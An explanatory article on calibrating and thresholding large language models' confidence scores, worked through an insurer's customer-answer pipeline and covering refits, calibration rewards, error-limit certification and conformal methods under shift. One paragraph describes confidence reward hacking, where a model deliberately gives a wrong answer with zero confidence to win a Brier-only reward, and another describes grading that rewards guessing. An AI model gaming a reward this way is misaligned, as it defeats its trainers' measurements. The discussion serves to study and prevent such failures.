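Calibration can differ widely between sets of questions. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence stated by GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The ECE was 0.021 on multiple-choice science questions (SciQ) and 0.325 on short factual questions (SimpleQA). A developer who tested mostly science questions would have missed the poor calibration on SimpleQA.

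The insurer should therefore measure calibration separately for each important topic. It could also fit a separate map for each, but 20 labeled cases about empty houses are too few for binning and barely enough for a rough Platt curve. It may be safer to send all questions on that topic to an adviser until the insurer has more labels.

### What a refit can't separate

A map fitted to one score, like a threshold, can't separate the six wrong drafts with a raw score of 1.00 from the 594 right ones with the same score. Platt scaling with a positive *a* and temperature scaling also keep the other drafts in the same order. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that AUROC therefore stays the same under any such rescaling. Binning and isotonic regression can lose information when they merge different scores.

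Ties become a serious problem if a model gives only a few distinct scores. Suppose 580 of 1,000 drafts share the top score and 4% of those 580 are wrong. An insurer that tolerates a 3% error rate has no usable threshold, because it must accept all 580 or none.

Sun and colleagues call this the score granularity gap. They compared seven ways of building a score, using nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 25 usable model-dataset pairs. Across these pairs, stated confidence had a median of six distinct levels, and in the median pair 58% of cases shared a single level. GPT-4o-mini used only two levels on one dataset.

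Asking the model for three decimal places, the most direct remedy, made the ranking worse in all six pairs tested. It worked better, though it took more work, to ask each model ten narrower questions about every case, such as whether two sentences used the same words, and train a logistic regression to combine the answers. The median number of score levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied scores shrank from 58% of cases to 3%.

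More levels didn't usually improve the ranking. The combined score separated "yes" cases from "no" cases better than stated confidence did in only four of the 25 pairs. Combining answers to ten paraphrases of the original question did better in nine. Results were similar for the area under the risk-coverage curve, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones rather than "yes" from "no". Stated confidence had the better area in 12 pairs and the combined score in 10. The clearest gains came with weak models, while some stronger ones got much worse.

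Token probabilities offered finer scores from a single call, but only two of the nine models provided them. With GPT-4o-mini's raw scores, at most 5% of cases appeared acceptable at a 5% error limit. Temperature scaling raised that share to between 63% and 75% without changing the ranking of the cases. The share rose because Sun and colleagues had tried only 200 evenly spaced thresholds, and most of the raw scores were above 0.99, where there were too few thresholds to separate them. A developer who can set the threshold at any exact value would gain nothing from the rescaling.

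### Training a classifier on several scores

The layer needs more information about each draft to separate those that share a score. Anyone who tests a confidence score already has labeled cases, and Mbacke and colleagues use those cases to build a better score.

One method puts some of the labeled questions in a reference set. For each new question, a program finds the 20 most similar reference questions and looks up whether the model answered them correctly. A classifier then uses these results, the model's stated confidence and measures of agreement among repeated answers to predict whether the new answer is right. The classifier is either a logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. If the insurer's model had often been wrong about empty houses, the classifier could lower its estimate for the burst-pipe draft even if the model stated high confidence.

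The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. "Agreement" is the best of three scores based on 20 extra answers.

| Questions | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: classifier | ECE: stated confidence | ECE: after temperature scaling | ECE: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Google searches | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
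| Science (SciQ) | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Short facts (SimpleQA) | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

The classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of these four datasets and three sizes of GPT-4.1, but its gains over the best single score were often small. Mbacke and colleagues also report the better of their two kinds of classifier for each measure, which may slightly overstate the classifier's performance.

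Temperature scaling, which fits only one number, was at least as well calibrated as the classifier in six of the 12 cases. It failed badly for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, possibly because it never moves a probability across 0.5 and so can't correct high confidence in answers that are usually wrong. The insurer could therefore try a simple refit first and train a classifier only if the refit does poorly in the test on fresh cases.

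Much of the classifier's ranking ability on SimpleQA came from the extra answers. Without them, its AUROC for GPT-4.1 fell from 0.782 to 0.667, although its ECE of 0.088 was still about half that of temperature scaling. The datasets had between 4,326 and 10,000 questions, so an insurer with 1,000 labels spread over many topics would find fewer close matches in its reference set.

### Grading that rewards guessing

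A developer can also try to make the model itself better at stating its confidence or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the way models are usually graded discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

A leaderboard based on SimpleQA accuracy would rank o4-mini above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though o4-mini gave far more wrong answers. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary for OpenAI, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

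They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for declining. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 0.90, the deduction for a wrong answer is 9 points. The insurer's gains and losses have the same ratio, since sending a right answer gains it £7 compared with calling an adviser, and sending a wrong one loses it £63.

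*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple safeguard on four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. This supports the paper's argument that grading on accuracy encourages hallucinations, but it doesn't show how much model behavior would improve if benchmarks changed their grading.

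### Training with a reward for calibration

The same incentive exists in training. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and training strengthens whatever is rewarded. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted its Brier score from the reward. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

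reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the model's stated confidence q equals p. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.64 if the model states 80%, but only 0.60 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

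If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can occur on practical datasets and derives conditions that prevent it. Adding a reward for correctness isn't always enough. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence.

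Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions from HotpotQA. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer. They compared RLCR with ordinary training and with a separate classifier that estimated whether the ordinary model's answers were right. They also tested all three on six datasets not used in training.

| Reward in training | Source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE |
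|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | Separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | Stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR turned a stated confidence that carried no information about correctness into a well-calibrated score, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

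The advantage over a separate classifier was less consistent. After training on mathematics instead, both methods had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematical questions, but the classifier had the better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). But the classifier was a second model of the same size, so using it took more computation. The small loss in accuracy may not be typical, because *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that existing methods of rewarding accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduced performance on mathematics.

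### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

An insurer that rents its model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can change the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that told models how each answer would be scored, for example 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

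They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53.3% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22.0% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% |

I-CALM removed many errors but also lowered yield from about 45% to 36%. At the same coverage, an ordinary threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence did slightly better. I-CALM beat the threshold on the other two models, narrowly for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (32.2% against 33.0%) and more clearly for Llama 3 8B (51.5% against 57.1%).

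The models didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 70%, so a model that estimated its chances accurately and applied that threshold would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when almost certain. The share of its answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%, but GPT-5 mini still answered some questions even though declining would always have earned more. An insurer therefore can't write its real costs into the prompt and expect the model to apply the matching threshold.

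### Whether better training replaces a refit

The evidence so far suggests that calibration learned in training doesn't carry over well to other kinds of question. RLCR's ECE was 0.03 on the kind of question used in training but 0.21 on other datasets, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar questions is often high. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is far too large for a policy that treats 0.90 and 0.80 differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to decision-only models such as Jev, says that calibration rewards encourage calibration but don't guarantee it, and advises checking the result on held-out data. Once the insurer has labeled the cases for that check, it can use them to fit a one- or two-parameter correction to the scores with little extra work.

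Confidence scores need even more correction when a model is trained for accuracy alone. Sarfati and colleagues found that Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict world events, was overconfident. Probes trained on its internal activations were much better calibrated than its stated confidence.

If a score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, rescaling can't make it useful for filtering, but better training can improve it. Damani and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level, after ordinary training and 0.69 after RLCR. If a model's stated confidence is already accurate on the insurer's own questions, the insurer should use it unchanged, because a map fitted to a few dozen cases could make it less accurate.

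## Setting the threshold for accepting an answer

Once the insurer has usable probabilities, it has to decide how high one must be before a draft goes to the customer without review. If the probabilities are calibrated, it can calculate this threshold from the costs of errors and reviews. It can also choose a threshold that keeps the share of accepted answers that are wrong below a set limit, which requires only a score that ranks drafts well and enough labeled cases to test it.

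### A threshold from costs

The insurer's threshold of 0.90 assumed that advisers never make mistakes. Suppose the insurer measures its costs again. A review takes £8 of an adviser's time, advisers get 3% of reviewed cases wrong, and a wrong answer costs £100 whoever sends it. A right answer costs nothing. A review then costs £8 plus 3% of £100, or £11 in all. Sending a draft that has probability p of being right costs 100(1 − p) on average. The two costs are equal at p = 0.89, so the insurer should accept a draft only if its probability is above 0.89. The general rule is:

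accept if p > 1 − r − c/L

Here r is the reviewers' error rate, c is the cost of a review and L is the loss from a wrong answer. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule of this kind for sending doubtful readings of invoices and bank statements to a person.

The next table applies these costs to the 1,000 questions in the four score bands.

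| Policy | Errors sent without review | Cost of those errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| Accept the top three bands | 36 | £3,600 | £1,100 | £4,700 |
| Accept the top two bands | 16 | £1,600 | £2,200 | £3,800 |
| Accept only the top band | 6 | £600 | £4,400 | £5,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | £0 | £11,000 | £11,000 |

Accepting the answers in the top two bands costs least, as the threshold of 0.89 implies. Reviewing every answer costs more than reviewing none, partly because the advisers would make 30 errors of their own.

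The threshold moves when any of the costs change:

| Change | Threshold | Bands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | Top two |
| A wrong answer costs £20 | 0.57 | Top three |
| A wrong answer costs £1,000 | 0.962 | Top one |
| A review costs £20 | 0.77 | Top three |
| Advisers get 10% of cases wrong | 0.82 | Top two |

The threshold never rises above 0.97, however harmful a wrong answer would be, because an adviser who is wrong 3% of the time can't improve on a draft that is more than 97% likely to be right. This assumes advisers are wrong equally often on every kind of case, but they probably find some cases easier than others, and a wrong draft may sway them.

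A single threshold also isn't enough if some wrong answers do more harm than others, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows. Suppose wrongly telling a customer "covered" costs the insurer £100, but wrongly telling her "not covered" costs £800 because she may abandon a valid claim. The thresholds are then 0.89 for "covered" and 0.96 for "not covered". If an answer has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the insurer would send it if it is "covered" but review it if it is "not covered".

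If the insurer has too few advisers to review every draft below the threshold, it should start with the reviews that save the most. The first 100 reviews, from the bottom band, save an average of £64 − £11 = £53 each, and the next 100, from the 0.80 band, save £9 each. Reviewing drafts from the 0.95 band would lose £6 each. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the order should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the error. An adviser can correct a misread clause, but may not be able to resolve a contradiction in the policy itself. In a test on public data with enough capacity to review 20% of cases, a ranking that also considered whether reviewers could fix the error did about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure of harm avoided. It did better on another, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

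The insurer should apply these costs in code and leave them out of the prompt. Zong and colleagues found that models barely responded to a larger stated penalty for errors. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) found that stating a high cost made probabilities less useful in automated code review, where a model estimates whether a proposed change is acceptable. The experimenters obtained each probability twice, once with a prompt that set equal costs for the possible errors and once with a prompt that set a high cost. A program then applied the same high-cost threshold to both sets. For all four systems tested, the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt led to lower losses. However, at most 2.25% of the proposed changes were approved using those probabilities, so much of the reduction in losses probably came from approving almost nothing.

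### A threshold from an error limit

Some organizations can't put a price on an error, for example when it could injure someone. They may instead set a limit on selective risk, such as 5%. The insurer could test whether a threshold stays within this limit by using a calibration set of labeled cases held back for the purpose.

Suppose the calibration set has the same counts as the four-band example. If the insurer accepts the top two bands, 16 of 800 drafts are wrong, so the observed risk is 2%. Another 800 drafts might contain 10 errors or 22. An upper confidence bound allows for this variation. The exact Clopper-Pearson method finds the error rate at which a sample of 800 would have only a 5% chance of containing 16 errors or fewer. That rate is about 3.0%, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the true risk is no higher.

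A simpler method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin that depends only on the number of accepted cases, n, and the permitted chance of a wrong conclusion, δ:

upper bound = observed risk + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With n = 800 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points and the bound is 6.3%. This bound is much looser than the exact bound because it does not account for error counts varying less when errors are rare.

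Lonkar formally proves that a sample with no errors doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 299 accepted drafts would have a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance of containing no errors, which is just under 5%. Certifying a 1% limit at 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 accepted drafts with no errors, or 473 if one is wrong. With the Hoeffding bound, it takes about 15,000 even if none are wrong.

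All these bounds require the calibration cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If someone shuffled last month's labeled questions with next month's new ones, no statistical test should be able to tell them apart. A random sample of the insurer's own questions can meet this condition as long as the mix of questions, the model and the scoring method stay the same.

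### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Each bound above is valid for a threshold chosen in advance. If the insurer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best, it is more likely to pick one that did well by luck. If it tries four, and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 20%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each of the four bounds must hold with 98.75% confidence instead of 95%.

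| Bands accepted | Wrong / accepted | Observed risk | Exact bound | Exact bound, corrected for four thresholds | Hoeffding bound, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 6 / 600 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Top two | 16 / 800 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 6.3% |
| Top three | 36 / 900 | 4.0% | 5.2% | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| All | 100 / 1,000 | 10.0% | 11.7% | 12.3% | 13.9% |

The insurer can accept the top two bands with a limit of 5% and the corrected exact bound. The top three bands have an observed risk of only 4%, but the data can't rule out a true risk above 5%. The insurer can't certify any threshold with the Hoeffding bound.

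Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ. The insurer sets the order of the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. Each test can use the full 5% because the insurer can't continue after a failure until another threshold passes by chance. Here the top band and the top two bands would pass, and then testing would stop. However, the strictest threshold accepts the fewest cases, so it may fail for lack of data and end the sequence before a usable threshold is tested.

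Another option is to choose a threshold on half of the labeled cases and certify it on the other half. This also requires no correction, but the results are less precise because each step uses only half of the cases.

### An abstention method tested on seven models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) combines these steps in a method called CIC. CIC takes any uncertainty score and computes an upper bound on the error rate for each candidate threshold. It then selects the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this bound within the limit. If no threshold meets this condition, CIC reports that the limit is unattainable.

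They tested CIC on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy calculated from ten answers per question. They split each dataset in half at random 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table gives results for four of the models on trivia questions with a 5% limit. The last two columns are averages over the splits in which the exact bound certified a threshold.

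| Model | Error rate without abstention | Splits certified, Hoeffding | Splits certified, exact | Coverage, exact | Selective risk, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 0 | 100 | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 48 | 100 | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 0 | 66 | 23.8% | 3.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 0 | 1 | 29.9% | 5.7% |

Qwen2.5-14B could answer 62% of the questions with one bound and none with another. CIC could accept more answers from Llama than from Qwen2.5-14B, even though Llama made more errors overall. This suggests that semantic entropy separated Llama's right and wrong answers better.

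The proof of CIC's guarantee doesn't cover the procedure in these experiments. It assumes a fixed list of K thresholds and uses δ/K for each one, while the published algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold and uses the full δ each time. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which requires stopping at the first failure, but their algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes. They also report the average error over the splits, while the guarantee concerns how often the error exceeds the limit. The averages are mostly below the limit, so the method may work well in practice, but an insurer that needs the guarantee should use the δ/K correction or stop at the first failure.

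The guarantee also depends on how answers are labeled. On the trivia questions, an answer counted as right if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6, so the method controls the rate of answers scoring below 0.6 rather than the rate of false answers.

### The least that a system must withhold

Before it collects hundreds of labels, the insurer can check whether a limit is realistic. If the model's error rate is μ and the limit is α, even a perfect score must withhold at least this share of the answers:

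(μ − α) / (1 − α)

With an error rate of 10% and a limit of 2%, the insurer must withhold at least 8.2% of answers. It withholds 20% to reach an observed risk of 2%, and the extra 11.8 percentage points are due to imperfect ranking.

Kotte (2026) uses this formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* to explain why many systems can't meet strict limits. On one set of search questions, five open models were wrong about 80% of the time on average, so a 10% limit would require withholding at least 78% of their answers. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit. With limits below 20%, the Hoeffding bound certified a threshold in 51 of them, and the best of three bounds did so in 80. A tighter bound helped, but most of the models were wrong too often to meet the limits.

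### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use a calibration set to limit how often a certain kind of error occurs, without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. Researchers often use the term loosely for three different guarantees. The table shows each with a 10% limit.

| Method | What the system returns | What the method limits |
|---|---|---|
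| Prediction set | A list of possible answers | At most 10% of lists leave out the right answer |
| Claim removal | The answer without its doubtful claims | At most 10% of shortened answers contain a false claim |
| Upper bound on selective risk | The whole draft or nothing | At most 10% of accepted drafts are wrong |

Suppose the insurer uses 99 labeled cases to build prediction sets. For each case, it records the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. It then sets a cutoff that 90 of the 99 probabilities reach, say 0.25. For a new question, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model assigns the burst-pipe question 0.60 for "covered", 0.30 for "not covered" and 0.10 for "covered in part", the set contains the first two. At least 90% of such sets will contain the right answer if the cases are exchangeable. The literature calls this share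 "coverage", which is unrelated to the share of answers that a decision layer accepts.

A designer might accept an answer only when its set contains no other, but the 10% limit on errors applies to all the sets together. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain a single answer, and all 100 errors are among those 500. The error rate across all sets is 10%, which is within the limit, but 20% of the accepted answers are wrong.

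Claim removal suits longer answers. A program scores each claim in an answer, for example with an entailment model. For each calibration question, it finds the lowest threshold that would leave only true claims. It then picks a threshold high enough for the required share of questions. With 50 questions and a 90% target, this is the 46th lowest of the 50 thresholds. For new answers, the program removes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

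Removing claims can't add missing information, so the customer with the burst pipe still wouldn't learn about the 30-day limit.

### Claim removal with shifted data

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested claim removal on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model receives relevant documents along with the question. The researchers supplied suitable reference material themselves, so their results do not reflect errors in finding documents.

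The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual because it contains no false claim, so the researchers also measured how many answers still contained at least one claim and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter removed many true claims and often left answers that were empty or contained little information. Small entailment models selected claims at least as well as language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

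In one test that deliberately broke exchangeability, they calibrated the threshold on 50 examples written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by Qwen3-4B. The share of answers without a false claim fell below the target, most clearly at strict targets and on mathematics. Some entailment-based scores still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and these scores didn't meet it consistently with other models.

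In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew, and it stayed far below the target when the calibration set contained too few of them. Adding a large enough share of false claims to the calibration set restored factuality, but many more answers then came out empty.

These results are consistent with the mathematics, which assumes exchangeable data. They show that a company can lose the guarantee by replacing the model that writes its answers, even if its customers' questions stay the same.

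### Changes in temperature and numerical precision

A company can also lose the guarantee without changing its model or its questions. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed the temperature and the numerical precision (the number of bits used to store each parameter), which operators often adjust to save memory or alter a model's behavior. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters under 12 combinations of these settings, always with a target of 90%.

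Changing the temperature changes the probabilities the system uses to build its sets. In the burst-pipe example, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The right answer, "not covered", falls from 0.30 to 0.20, which is below the old cutoff of 0.25, so it drops out of the set.

The table gives the share of prediction sets that contained the right answer when the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the models.

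| Questions | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Common sense | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Topic classification | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The size of the loss varied with the model and the dataset, and some mismatches raised the share above the target. The share was consistently most sensitive to a mismatch when the temperature in use was low. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either setting alone can cause the problem. But their averages don't isolate the effect of precision, because they include calibrations in which both settings differed from those in use.

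The audit covered prediction sets for questions with a fixed list of answers. A threshold on a confidence score should have the same weakness whenever the settings affect the score. An insurer that rents its model may not know when the provider changes those settings.

### Repairs for known and measurable changes

If the insurer knows its new settings, the simplest fix is to recalibrate. If the settings vary unpredictably, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each combination of settings and always using the most cautious cutoff. This restored the 90% target in nearly all their tests, but made the lists of answers longer.

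A change in the questions is harder to plan for. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new questions. The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns every question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A classifier learns to distinguish old questions from new ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives an old question an 80% chance of being new, that question gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
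3. The system sets the cutoff for its prediction sets from the weighted cases.

Only the old questions need labels, but weighting them reduces the effective sample size. If 900 old cases have a weight of 0.5 and 100 have a weight of 5, the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 331 equally weighted ones. The method makes the sets larger to account for this.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on 17 school and university subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. The coverage target was 90%. For every model, standard conformal prediction fell well below the target on some pairs, and for several models it missed the target on more than half. Weighting raised median coverage for every model, most where the standard method had done worst, and made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

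Weighting can't restore the full guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that the result can still miss the target by an amount that depends on how differently the model's scores behave on old and new questions. If the insurer shortens the 30-day limit to 14 days, customers may ask the same questions as before. The classifier would detect no change, although some of the old labels would now be wrong.

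### SHIFT-JEV

Saeed and colleagues tested error limits on models that, like Jev, choose from a fixed list of options. Their method, SHIFT-JEV, trains a risk score on several signals, including the gap between the two most likely options and whether the choice changes when the options are reordered. The method certifies one threshold on familiar tasks and another on two unfamiliar tasks set aside for calibration. It applies the stricter threshold to new inputs that don't resemble the familiar ones.

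The researchers compared SHIFT-JEV with simpler rules under nine kinds of shift, such as new topics, different proportions of right answers and requests that fit none of the ordinary options. They trained each of two Qwen3 models three times, which gave 27 tests per model. The table shows how many tests exceeded a 10% limit and the average coverage.

| Rule for accepting a choice | 0.6B model: tests over the limit | 0.6B model: coverage | 4B model: tests over the limit | 4B model: coverage |
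|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability, certified threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Prediction set with only one option | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| Trained uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every input | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

On the smaller model, training a risk score helped most. All the main scores ranked errors almost equally well within a task, so the gain probably came from making one threshold work for tasks with different numbers of options. Detecting unfamiliar inputs and applying a different threshold to them added little. The stricter threshold worked best when applied to every input, but Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after examining the results, so it needs a new test.

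With a 5% error limit, SHIFT-JEV accepted almost nothing. The certification step had about 400 familiar cases, too few to certify that limit unless the accepted choices were nearly free of errors. In one of the six runs, fixed-sequence testing stopped at the strictest threshold even though later ones would have passed.

SHIFT-JEV also monitors for shifts as cases arrive. Signals based on confidence or input content detected new topics almost every time, but they missed nearly every change in how often each option was the right answer, because each input still resembled earlier ones. A simple comparison of how often the model chose each option detected 95% to 99% of the most severe of these changes, after about 36 cases. It also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of the streams without a shift.

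Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm only partly solved the problem. On general exam questions, it reduced the share of simulated streams that exceeded the 10% limit from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one.

The last part of SHIFT-JEV retrains the model on labeled cases from the new setting and keeps the update only if accuracy improves on cases held back for testing. The smaller model reached 70.5% average accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the best rival method. The larger model was 0.4 to 1.4 points behind the rivals because 80 test cases were too few to confirm a small but useful gain. After each update, SHIFT-JEV certifies a new threshold on 160 cases, which worked for some tasks and failed badly for others. On financial news, the threshold accepted the smaller model's answers for only 1.2% of inputs, and 40% of those answers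 were wrong.

### Thresholds that adapt to feedback

Another proposed fix adjusts the threshold after each outcome, and is meant to make it stricter when too many accepted answers prove wrong. Kotte tested this on 16 transfers from one dataset to another, all with an error rate above the limit before any filtering. After filtering, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 14 of them, both with a fixed threshold and with the adaptive one at each of seven step sizes.

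These failures may not extend to other adaptive thresholds. Kotte's published formula lowers the minimum score after an error, which lets more answers through. If the experiments followed the formula, the threshold moved in the wrong direction. But Kotte reports that the adaptive method reduced violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, which would be surprising if the code had the same fault.

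Kotte's alternative is a monitor that receives the right answer to every question, including those the system withheld, and releases answers only while the evidence supports the limit. It correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, and it released 65% to 97% of the answers where the limit was attainable. But someone has to label every case, so the insurer would save little of its advisers' time. Labelling a smaller random sample is more practical for monitoring after launch, though it would reveal problems more slowly.

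### Single cases and groups

Even when nothing shifts, an error limit applies only to the accepted answers as a whole. If the insurer certifies a risk of at most 5%, a particular customer's answer may still be much more likely than that to be wrong. The confidence level describes the procedure rather than her case. If the insurer repeated the whole procedure with many calibration sets, at most about one in 20 would lead it to choose a threshold that breaks the limit.

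The risk for a particular group of answers can also be much higher than the overall risk. The overall risk for the 800 accepted drafts is 2%, but six of the 20 drafts about empty houses are wrong (30%).

Lonkar therefore recommends separate limits for the most important kinds of information, such as amounts and account numbers, so that good results elsewhere can't compensate for failures there. The organization should set these limits before it looks at the test results. Each group with its own limit needs its own labeled cases. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for empty houses is within even a 5% limit, the insurer would need at least 59 accepted drafts on that topic, all without an error.

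## Handling the answers that are not accepted

Each month the insurer withholds 200 answers and passes them all to advisers. Some could be handled more cheaply, but the right method depends on why the model is likely to be wrong.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact that a document contains | It never received the end of clause 12 | Retrieve the text and answer again |
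| The question is ambiguous | "Is my flat covered?" from a customer who insures two | Ask which flat |
| Several answers are valid | "Name something my policy covers" | Give one or a short list |
| The case is hard | Two clauses seem to conflict | Escalate to a stronger model or an adviser |
| No available route is good enough | "How will the payout affect my taxes?" | Decline and say who can help |

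Choosing the wrong remedy for an uncertain answer wastes effort. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that retrieval can't reveal what a user meant, and that asking users for facts they may not know tries their patience without helping.

Suppose declining a question costs the insurer £15 in lost goodwill. A typical policy question costs £11 to review, so the insurer should review it. But if advisers get 40% of tax questions wrong, passing one to them costs £48 on average (£8 for the review plus 40% of the £100 cost of a wrong answer), so the insurer should decline it.

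### Why one score can't identify the cause

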